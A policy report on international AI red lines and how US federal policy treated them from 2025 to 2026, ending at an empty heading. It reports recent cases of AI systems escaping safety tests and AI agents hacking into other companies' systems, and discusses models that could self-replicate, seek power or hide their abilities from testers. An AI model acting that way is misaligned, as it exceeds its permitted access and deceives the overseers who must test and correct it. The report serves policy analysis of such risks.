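# AI red lines and the US federal government since 2025: what closed, what reopened, and the routes around it

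## What AI red lines are and what they need from a government

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do or be able to do, meant to hold regardless of the benefits of crossing it. Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have drafted such limits and looked for governments to adopt them. The United States matters a great deal to this effort because many of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) are American. In 2025, the Trump administration rejected AI safety as a frame for policy. In 2026, parts of the federal government took up some of the same dangers again, as matters of national security and "super intelligence". How much room this leaves for the scientists' proposals depends on what a red line needs from a government.

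A red line is closer to an arms-control ban than to the safety rules for cars or medicines, because it doesn't let regulators accept some risk in return for benefits. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a petition to governments run by two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, distinguishes limits on uses from limits on behaviours. Limits on use bar people and organisations from using a system in certain ways, such as letting it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Limits on behaviour concern what the system itself can do, such as copy itself without authorisation.

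A government can enforce a ban on a use of AI as it enforces any other law, by looking for people who break it. A ban on a capability is harder to enforce because someone has to find out whether a system has that capability, preferably before the system leaves the laboratory, and the company that built it knows far more about it than any outsider.

### Scientists as unofficial diplomats

Much of the drafting has happened in scientist dialogues, unofficial meetings where researchers from rival countries work out common positions for governments. This is known as track two diplomacy. Participants may have links to their governments but speak only for themselves, according to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which is in effect a manual for organisers. The paper supports such meetings partly as a way to address a coordination problem. American and Chinese developers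 each have a reason to neglect safety if they expect the other side to neglect it. A joint statement gives each side evidence that experts on the other side are also worried about safety.

The manual also warns that government officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy, and that a scientist who meets colleagues from a rival power can lose credibility at home. It notes that Chinese participants will, on average, be closer to their government than the Americans are to theirs, which may restrict what they can say.

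The usual precedent is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, credits them with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and others. Even if that credit is deserved, governments still had to negotiate, sign and police the treaties, because scientists can supply the text and the personal contacts but cannot bind anyone.

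The best-known dialogues on AI are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Heide, who co-wrote the manual, now heads the Safe AI Forum, which organises the dialogues.

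### The five red lines of Beijing

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-funded research institute, as partner. Its product was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five red lines and presents them as a list to build on:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, unless humans explicitly approve and assist.
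- Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
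- Deception: no AI system should be able consistently to mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The wording is inconsistent, which matters to anyone who has to apply it. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern ability, so a system that could mount a ruinous cyberattack crosses the line even if it never does so. The line on power seeking concerns actions, but there is no unit for measuring "unduly". The weapons line concerns the effect on other people, so a tester cannot apply it by examining the model alone. Applying "substantially" requires a comparison with what the same people could have done with textbooks and a search engine. The other lines depend on the deception line, because a model that can hide its abilities from testers makes every test result suspect.

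The signatories knew the lines were not yet ready for use. They called for methods to "operationalize" them before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing one. They also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems do not cross the lines.

Most of the statement's remaining requests are for governments. It asks them to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that they know what exists within their borders and can stop the distribution of a dangerous model. It also asks regulators in different countries to align their requirements. Under its proposal, a country whose rules fail an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI. Only governments with large markets could impose such a severe sanction.

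### What Venice added

In September 2024, the third dialogue, held in Venice, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The Beijing statement had already put the burden of proof on developers. Under the Venice statement, developers of frontier models would have to satisfy a domestic authority that nothing they build or release crosses red lines like the five from Beijing.

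In rough outline, experts would first set early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be approaching a red line. A model below them would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the design is safe. Other safety-critical branches of engineering already use such arguments. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims. A state could go further and forbid more training or deployment until independent experts had approved the safety case. Monitoring would continue after release, and automated checks could shut a model down if someone ran it outside the conditions that the safety case assumed.

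The statement places an international body above the national authorities. This body would bring those authorities together and make sure that every state adopts minimum precautions: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires (conditions fixed in advance that trigger a response). Over time, it could also set standards for verifying that countries apply their own rules.

One objection is that the science needed to control and safeguard very advanced systems does not exist yet, as the same statement admits, so a regulator might spend years judging safety cases that nobody knows how to make well. The political difficulty is more immediate, because everything in the Venice design depends on the domestic authority. If the United States has none, American developers have no regulator at home to convince, and the international body lacks the member it most needs. Countries without frontier developers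 can join easily enough, but their membership does little to solve the problem.

Later meetings have continued to ask states to act. According to Tsinghua University's summary, the 2026 London statement calls for coordinated prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. It warns that within a year, non-state actors with minimal technical capacity will have some cyberattack capabilities that only states have had.

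### Four things a government can do with a red line

In the rest of this report, a government counterpart is an office that can do some or all of four things with a red line. These criteria are this report's own and have no official standing, but each corresponds to a request to states in the Beijing and Venice statements.

- Receive: officials responsible for the subject take the proposal in and can put it on their government's agenda. On the second day in Beijing the scientists presented their lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to the organisers' own account in FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).
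- Measure: government testers find out how close a model comes to the line. In November 2024, TIME reported, the American and British AI safety institutes released findings from a test of the biological and cyber capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the US company Anthropic.
- Enforce: an authority with legal power stops or punishes a developer or user who crosses the line. The European Union's AI Act bans applications in its "unacceptable risk" tier.
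- Negotiate: diplomats seek the same limit from other governments. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, and not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

A government can have one of these without the others, and the combinations are not equally useful. Officials can welcome a proposal without committing to act on it. A government that can measure but not enforce produces reports that developers are free to ignore. Enforcement without measurement can work for a ban on a use, but hardly for a ban on a capability. If a government cannot enforce rules at home, its negotiators can offer other countries only what its companies are willing to do anyway.

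### The United States at the end of 2024

By this standard, the United States had a partial counterpart before the change of administration. Its centre was the US AI Safety Institute, an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set up the institute after a 2023 executive order. Congress had not created it by statute, so the Trump administration was able to reshape it in June 2025 without asking Congress.

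The institute got access to models through memoranda it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), it would receive major new models before and after their public release. It would study how to evaluate them and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have withdrawn.

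The two institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, examining its biological and cyber capabilities, its performance on software and development tasks, and the safeguards meant to make it refuse harmful requests. They found that users could routinely get around those safeguards, which matched earlier research on other companies' systems. The tests covered matters close to the Beijing lines on weapons and cyberattacks, but the memoranda gave the American institute no power to hold back a model because of what it found. Tests of advanced systems were not mandatory either, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the network meeting described below that he supported making them so.

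In November 2024 the institute also took charge of a taskforce on AI and national security, with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and others. The fields it named included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks but not self-replication, power seeking or deception, though the list was open-ended. The US government's capacity to measure AI risks was therefore strongest where a red line overlapped with an older security concern, and weaker for loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

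The institute was tasked with addressing the risks of advanced AI, so the scientists at least had somewhere to send a proposal. That does not mean the institute took up the five lines, and NIST's 2024 announcements do not mention them.

Abroad, the United States worked through two separate channels. One was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the Commerce and State departments launched in San Francisco that November. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) names the United States as first chair and lists nine other members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. On paper, the network looks much like the Venice body, a forum that brings national authorities together.

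Its work was more modest. Testers from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined general academic knowledge, a type of factual error called closed-domain hallucination, and performance in several languages, none of which is a red line. The exercise showed that small differences in method can change the result, a problem that any future red-line test would share. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be, among other things, transparent and reproducible, and they announced over $11 million for research on synthetic content such as faked images. The members, which did not include China, set up no model registration or tripwires.

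The United States had a separate channel with China. On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first official talks on AI, following a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes a "candid and constructive" exchange about each side's approach to AI safety and risk. According to the Associated Press report in PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024), the Americans complained of China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure". The newsletter Geopolitechs concluded from the Chinese summary that the talks produced very limited consensus and no agreement or material outcome.

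In 2024, then, the United States had people with a mandate to negotiate and a counterpart willing to meet them. The one concrete result that year was the presidents' understanding on nuclear weapons. It is an important red line but an easy one compared with the Beijing list, because it limits what two governments do with their own arsenals. Neither has to test a company's model or order a company to do anything. The two governments discussed AI risk again in 2026.

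No federal statute prohibited developers from crossing any of the five red lines, and no federal office could stop a model that crossed one. Because federal enforcement had never existed, it was not among the things the Trump administration closed in 2025.

### A deadline at the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The campaign leaves the exact lines to scientists and diplomats. It envisions three layers of enforcement: a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body modelled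 on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The organisers' own timetable was less ambitious than the headline demand, and even if fully met, it would have left the treaty itself for later. They hoped for a first endorsement of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and an agreed list from a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By December, they hoped for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing ministers to open them.

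The campaign cites past treaties in response to the objection that rival powers will never agree. States concluded the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, and a coalition of smaller states and civil-society groups produced the Mine Ban Treaty without the largest military powers. The Mine Ban Treaty is the weaker precedent for AI, because a state can give up its own landmines, but a state without frontier AI developers has little to give up.

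No such agreement was in place by late November 2026. The closest step was a request for rules, issued on 22 September by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before release and asked UN members to consider a new international body. That body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The request cites recent cases of AI systems that escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which is similar to the conduct described in the Beijing line on cyberattacks.

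On 9 November a group of governments and seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed independent evaluations that would cover malicious use and loss of control. The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). On 21 November countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject with a much longer diplomatic history, agreed to two more years of discussion but made no commitment to binding limits. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

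Three days later Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. His request suggests that no such framework existed yet, and his deadline is almost a year later than the campaign's.

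## Why the Trump administration rejected AI safety rules and global governance

The Trump administration has made three arguments against AI safety rules, usually together. The first is that regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead over China. The second is that safety is a pretext for censorship, or for big companies to shut out smaller ones. The third is that international bodies should have no authority over American AI. These arguments are independent of one another and have very different consequences for a red line.

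### An order and a speech

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on which Biden had based his AI policy (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order.

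The new order is short and mostly administrative. Trump told three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. The order doesn't forbid federal offices from testing models or studying their dangers. But the only fault in AI systems it mentions is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which gave agencies more reason to drop safety work than to keep it.

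Vice President JD Vance made the administration's case at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. He told delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025), and said his subject was "AI opportunity". He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple a growing industry, a remark that the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treats as aimed at the European Union. He also argued that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration, which was not binding, so the refusal was mainly a signal to other governments.

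Vance's Paris speech allowed for some international rules. Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) quotes him asking for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it. At that point he wanted other governments to write lighter rules, and did not deny that they could write them together.

### The AI Action Plan

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. Its official summary, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with the claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Much of the plan covers power supply, chips, data centres, worker training and government use of AI. The parts on rules and risks are more mixed than the talk of a race suggests.

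The plan is hostile to federal regulation. AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI policy. The administration would ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and agencies would then revise or repeal those that do so unnecessarily. The administration would also review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, opened under Biden, checking for any theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation.

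The plan is softer on the states. It recommends that agencies that fund AI consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. It also says the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, but it does not define "prudent". In December 2025 Trump moved against state AI laws more directly, with the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

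The administration discusses international bodies under a heading about countering Chinese influence. It lists the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others, and complains that too many of their efforts promote burdensome regulation, or vague codes of conduct that advance a cultural agenda at odds with American values. Its complaint about China is narrower than the heading suggests. It says Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. That concern is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that China has captured anyone's AI safety rules. The administration wants the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to argue for rules that favour innovation, which requires American diplomats to keep attending.

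The plan keeps much of what the Biden administration had called AI safety, under other headings. The administration accepts that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with the developers. The administration reasons that because the United States leads in AI, foreign adversaries will soon have whatever dangerous capabilities American models have today.

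The administration's language is firmest on biosecurity. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. The administration wants to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and wants allies to help spread the practice to other countries. This is close to an enforceable international limit, but it applies to laboratories and their suppliers and places no duty on AI developers.

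The administration concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI where lives are at stake. It would therefore have DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead research on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), control of AI systems, and resistance to hostile inputs. The aim is to make AI more useful to the military, but the results could also help a tester who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities, which is the problem behind the Beijing red line on deception.

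The plan provides for testing on two items from the Beijing list, weapons and cyberattacks. None of its recommended actions deals with AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power or mislead their designers, and it attaches no consequence to a bad test result. In a passage on open models, which anyone can download and modify, the plan treats the decision whether and how to release a model as "fundamentally up to the developer". This is a bigger obstacle to red lines than the remarks about bureaucracy, because the Venice design would let a state block a release. The plan also encourages open release, after which nobody can recall the model.

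### What Kratsios told the UN and New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Vance and the plan had objected to the content of international rules, but Kratsios went further and objected to anyone having the authority to make them.

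He also dismissed the reason for making them, calling existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects the two positions by arguing that a government that doubts AI poses large-scale risks has little reason to accept global rules against them.

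The administration made its fullest version of the argument in February 2026 at the New Delhi summit, where the organisers of the Global Call had hoped for a first endorsement of red lines. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" in UN forums. He compared AI with nuclear power, which in his view could have brought abundance but was left unused for decades. He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects incumbents and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy.

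Kratsios told the summit that policies to safeguard the public interest are necessary if people are to trust AI. He supported a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property and to prevent censorship, and otherwise preferred rules for particular sectors and uses. Such rules can cover an AI system that reads X-rays or approves loans, but most of the Beijing lines have no obvious place in them, because an ability such as self-copying doesn't belong to any sector.

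Kratsios offered other governments American technology instead of common rules, along with finance for developing countries and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help them install it. Each country would then set its own policies for AI within its borders, which he called sovereignty. That sovereignty is incomplete, because a country that runs its public services on American models has a strong interest in what American developers build but would have no say in it under his scheme.

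### Rules and the race with China

Trump made the race argument to CBS in November 2026, in an interview quoted in the Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." The argument is that advanced AI brings economic and military power, that rules slow down American developers, and that China would not slow down in return. On this view, American rules would transfer power to China.

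The administration's argument depends mostly on the assumption that China would carry on even if the United States accepted limits. If both countries observed the same limit, neither would gain on the other, and the scientists have proposed common limits from the start. Some evidence suggests that Beijing is at least interested. According to the organisers, senior Chinese officials welcomed the 2024 red lines. Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that in November 2025 President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules. Neither fact shows that China would keep an agreement. Xi was also presenting his country as an alternative to the United States, and Chinese officials have suggested basing the body in Shanghai, so Washington would be unlikely to see it as neutral.

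Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is harder to defend. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that when his interviewer, the columnist Ross Douthat, objected that Beijing has the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump replied that whatever Xi says there is law. That reply more or less concedes Douthat's point, and a government with that much power over its companies could quickly impose a red line on them if it chose to.

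A better version of the race argument is that if American inspectors cannot tell whether a Chinese laboratory has crossed a capability line, an agreement might restrain only the side that keeps its word. The scientists have no full answer to this, and the Venice statement left verification standards for later. The administration's own Action Plan contains part of an answer. The administration wants to explore location checks on advanced AI chips to find those that have reached countries it distrusts. These checks are meant to enforce export controls, but a treaty on large training runs would probably need similar technology.

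Some red lines would also slow developers more than others. The race argument applies in full to a rule that makes developers wait months for experts to approve a safety case. A ban on models that copy themselves without permission would slow developers far less, since customers are not asking for such models. The ban on self-improvement, which the Beijing statement includes in the same red line, could slow them considerably, because a company that automates its own research might speed up everything else it does. The statement allows self-improvement with explicit human approval and assistance, so the delay would depend on how much human involvement a regulator required.

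Some critics deny that there is a trade-off. In *Trump’s Rabid Refusal to Regulate AI Isn’t Even Good for AI*, Aronoff (2026) argues that the administration's permissiveness harms AI companies as well as the public. The Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026) suggests that the race may not be the whole motive. According to the column, AI is holding up the American economy, and OpenAI and Anthropic plan to sell shares to the public, so regulation that frightened investors would hurt Trump politically. No official has given this reason, but if it is right, a Chinese promise to observe the same limits would not be enough to change American policy.

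### Censorship, incumbents and the word "safety"

The suspicion about censorship appears throughout the primary texts. In the Action Plan, the administration tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its framework for managing AI risks. It also wants federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". The worry has some basis, because people have used "AI safety" to mean content moderation as well as preventing disasters, and a rule against misinformation requires someone to decide what is false.

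But none of the five Beijing lines restricts political speech, not even the one on deception. Even if NIST deletes every reference to misinformation, federal testers can still check whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, as the plan proposes. The administration is also willing to have officials judge political content when that serves its aims. The plan would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

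The suspicion about incumbents is more serious. According to the Los Angeles Times columnist, in September 2026 Vance described calls for regulation from Amodei and from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a "Trojan horse". Established companies do sometimes welcome rules that their competitors cannot afford to follow, and a company of OpenAI's size could pay for a safety case with independent auditors much more easily than a newcomer could.

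The scientists' proposals reduce this problem by attaching the heavier duties to models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have little to do, but a new company about to catch up with the leaders would face the full burden, which would hurt competition. That doesn't mean the danger is invented, and the motives of the people who ask for a test don't affect whether a model passes it. Steve Bannon, a Trump loyalist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, neither of whom runs an AI company, agree that it is too dangerous to go ahead without a plan.

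That September Trump went from suspicion to denying the risk itself. He posted about an "AI Hoax" by his opponents and likened it to global warming, which he also regards as a scam. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign" to alarm the public. According to the Financial Express, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and insisted that robots "will not be taking over". If loss of control cannot happen, red lines on replication, power seeking and deception have little to prevent. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the administration's own plan, in which it admits that experts poorly understand the inner workings of these systems and calls for research on how to control them.

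### Who should have authority over American AI

The objection to international authority doesn't depend on the race or the size of the risk. Someone who believes that AI is extremely dangerous may still think that only elected American officials should regulate American companies. In New Delhi, Kratsios framed this as a matter of "national self-determination". Trump has called global governance a form of "coercion and dominance", according to Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism*, a newsletter article critical of his policy.

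One reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. The United States has accepted treaties on nuclear and biological weapons because it wanted other countries bound by the same restrictions. The Venice proposal would also keep most of the power within the United States, because an American authority would judge American developers. The sovereignty objection is stronger against the Beijing statement's threat to close markets to countries that fail an audit, which an American official could fairly call coercion.

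Staying away may also leave the United States with no part in global agreements on how to deal with AI disasters, as Axios (2025) pointed out after the UN meetings. Xi promoted his new organisation at a leaders' summit that Trump did not attend, and each American absence makes it easier for China to gain the influence that the Action Plan was meant to counter. Still, the United States loses less by its absence than most countries would. Nonzero observes that effective global governance is a remote prospect while one of the two AI superpowers rejects the idea, and administration officials may regard this as a good reason to keep rejecting it.

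The administration does pursue international restrictions of its own. It wants allies to copy American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Under the plan, allies who undercut those controls could face secondary tariffs and a rule that extends American controls to certain goods made abroad. The administration prefers agreements among selected governments and wants to avoid relying on treaty bodies alone. Its rejection is therefore narrower than "totally reject" implies, because it refuses to let outsiders restrict American companies but is willing to restrict foreign ones.

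### Guardrails, but not "globalist" ones

Trump's remarks on domestic rules changed considerably during 2026. In May, after meeting Xi in China, he told reporters that they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails" (QOSHE, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi*, 2026). Asked what kind, he gave almost no details. In July he told CNBC that "you need some guardrails, but you want to do as little as possible" (Subramanian, *Trump says he wants AI guardrails, but ‘as little as possible’*). By mid-September he was saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president.

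Not all Republicans followed Trump. *Trump's Angry New Tirades on AI Wreck GOP Midterm Strategy* (Sargent, 2026) describes the September posts as a problem for Republicans who were trying to appear concerned about AI. Senate Republican leader John Thune said that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, 2026). Thune had an interest in making the president sound flexible, but the next interview gave some support to his claim.

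The Republicans lost both houses of Congress on 3 November. Trump gave CBS an interview three days later, which was broadcast on 8 November, according to CBS News' *Donald Trump, the 2026 post-midterm elections interview* (2026). He was willing to work with Democrats on AI safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*, he told Douthat, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Trump still argued from the race with China, but he no longer ruled out all limits, only those he believed would leave the United States too far behind.

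Trump was vaguer about what the limit would be. Douthat reminded him that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent. Trump answered that the risk was not as real as people claimed and that the Justice Department could manage it, Lautier writes. He added that he had told the head of a large AI company, whom he did not name, to be ready to go to prison. Prosecutors can deter reckless executives, but they usually act after the damage is done, and they enforce existing statutes, none of which covers the five lines.

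Eleven days after the broadcast, Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI since September. The Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need careful management.

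Trump probably meant foreign control by "anything to control", given his audience and the word "globalist". Taken literally, the phrase would rule out the guardrails he had just accepted on CBS. If he meant foreign control, the two statements are compatible and fit the record since 2025. His officials have consistently rejected international authority over AI since the Security Council debate, while his view of domestic rules has changed from month to month and from interview to interview.

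### Which argument would stop a red line

The administration's objection to international authority would rule out a red line set by treaty, as the Global Call proposes, but not a US statute or an understanding between Washington and Beijing in which each government polices its own companies. Trump has raised something like that understanding with Xi.

The race argument would rule out a burdensome limit that only the United States observed. It is weaker against a limit that China also accepts, or one that places little burden on developers. Since November, Trump's test for a rule has been whether it would leave America far behind. A narrow ban on the most dangerous capabilities could pass that test, but a requirement to wait for government approval before every major release probably would not.

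The complaint about censorship is mostly an objection to the word "safety". The administration already wants tests for biological and cyber risks if they come under national security, so scientists can present the red lines on weapons and cyberattacks in those terms without changing their substance. The complaint about incumbents concerns which companies bear the cost of a rule, and thresholds that exempt smaller companies can partly address it. Renaming helps less with the red lines on replication, power seeking and deception, because Trump believes that AI will not escape human control. Scientists would still have to persuade him that it could.

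## From AI Safety Institute to CAISI and CAISSI

On 3 June 2025, seven weeks before the Trump administration published the Action Plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that its main AI testing office, the US AI Safety Institute, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office stayed within NIST and went on testing frontier models, so less changed that day than the new name suggests. The greater setbacks came in 2026, when the centre lost two directors and most of its freedom to publish.

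### What Lutnick changed

Lutnick gave his reasons in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is an odd description of the AI Safety Institute, which had no power to censor or regulate.

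Under the new mandate, CAISI is industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and helps them write voluntary standards. This gives companies a single office to deal with and gives the centre access to their models, but the centre has to stay on good terms with the companies to keep that access.

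CAISI also leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks how widely people use foreign AI, and checks adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour. It works on testing methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

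Lutnick wanted the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The old institute had also worked with other countries, but according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, it talked to allies about a level playing field for companies. If a foreign government now applied a red line to American models, CAISI might have to oppose it even if its own testers thought the limit was sensible, although the word "unnecessary" leaves some room for argument.

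The centre's domestic work changed less. Nextgov noted that guidelines, tests and evaluations remained the centre's main work. In 2024 the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had spoken of reducing the risks of models and using watermarks to distinguish synthetic content from real. The centre dropped the watermarks, but the scientists lost nothing by this because watermarks have little to do with the Beijing list.

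### The five red lines and the mandate

The table compares the Beijing red lines with the duties Lutnick announced.

| Red line | Place in the 2025 mandate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Could be read in | Self-copying could count as a capability that threatens national security, once someone demonstrates it. Self-improvement is harder to fit. |
| Power seeking | None | No listed risk resembles it. |
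| Assisting weapon development | Named in part | The list includes biosecurity and chemical weapons but not nuclear weapons. |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Cybersecurity comes first among the "demonstrable risks". |
| Deception | Could be read in for foreign systems | The centre looks for covert, malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI. |

The omission of nuclear weapons probably matters little, because the words "such as" leave the list open and the Action Plan added nuclear and radiological risks a few weeks later. The restriction on deception is more serious, because an American model could mislead its testers as easily as a Chinese one.

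"Demonstrable" is the most important word in the mandate, because a red line is most useful before any system has crossed it, when there may be little to demonstrate. Testers can partly get around this by creating the danger under controlled conditions, for example by checking whether a model can copy itself to another computer in a closed network. But someone has to decide that such a test is worth building, and Lutnick's list gives the centre little reason to do so.

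The case for such tests became stronger in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A scientist could now argue that loss of control is a demonstrable risk in Lutnick's sense. But the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that the centre kept a low profile on safety testing even while companies disclosed these attacks.

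### What the published tests found

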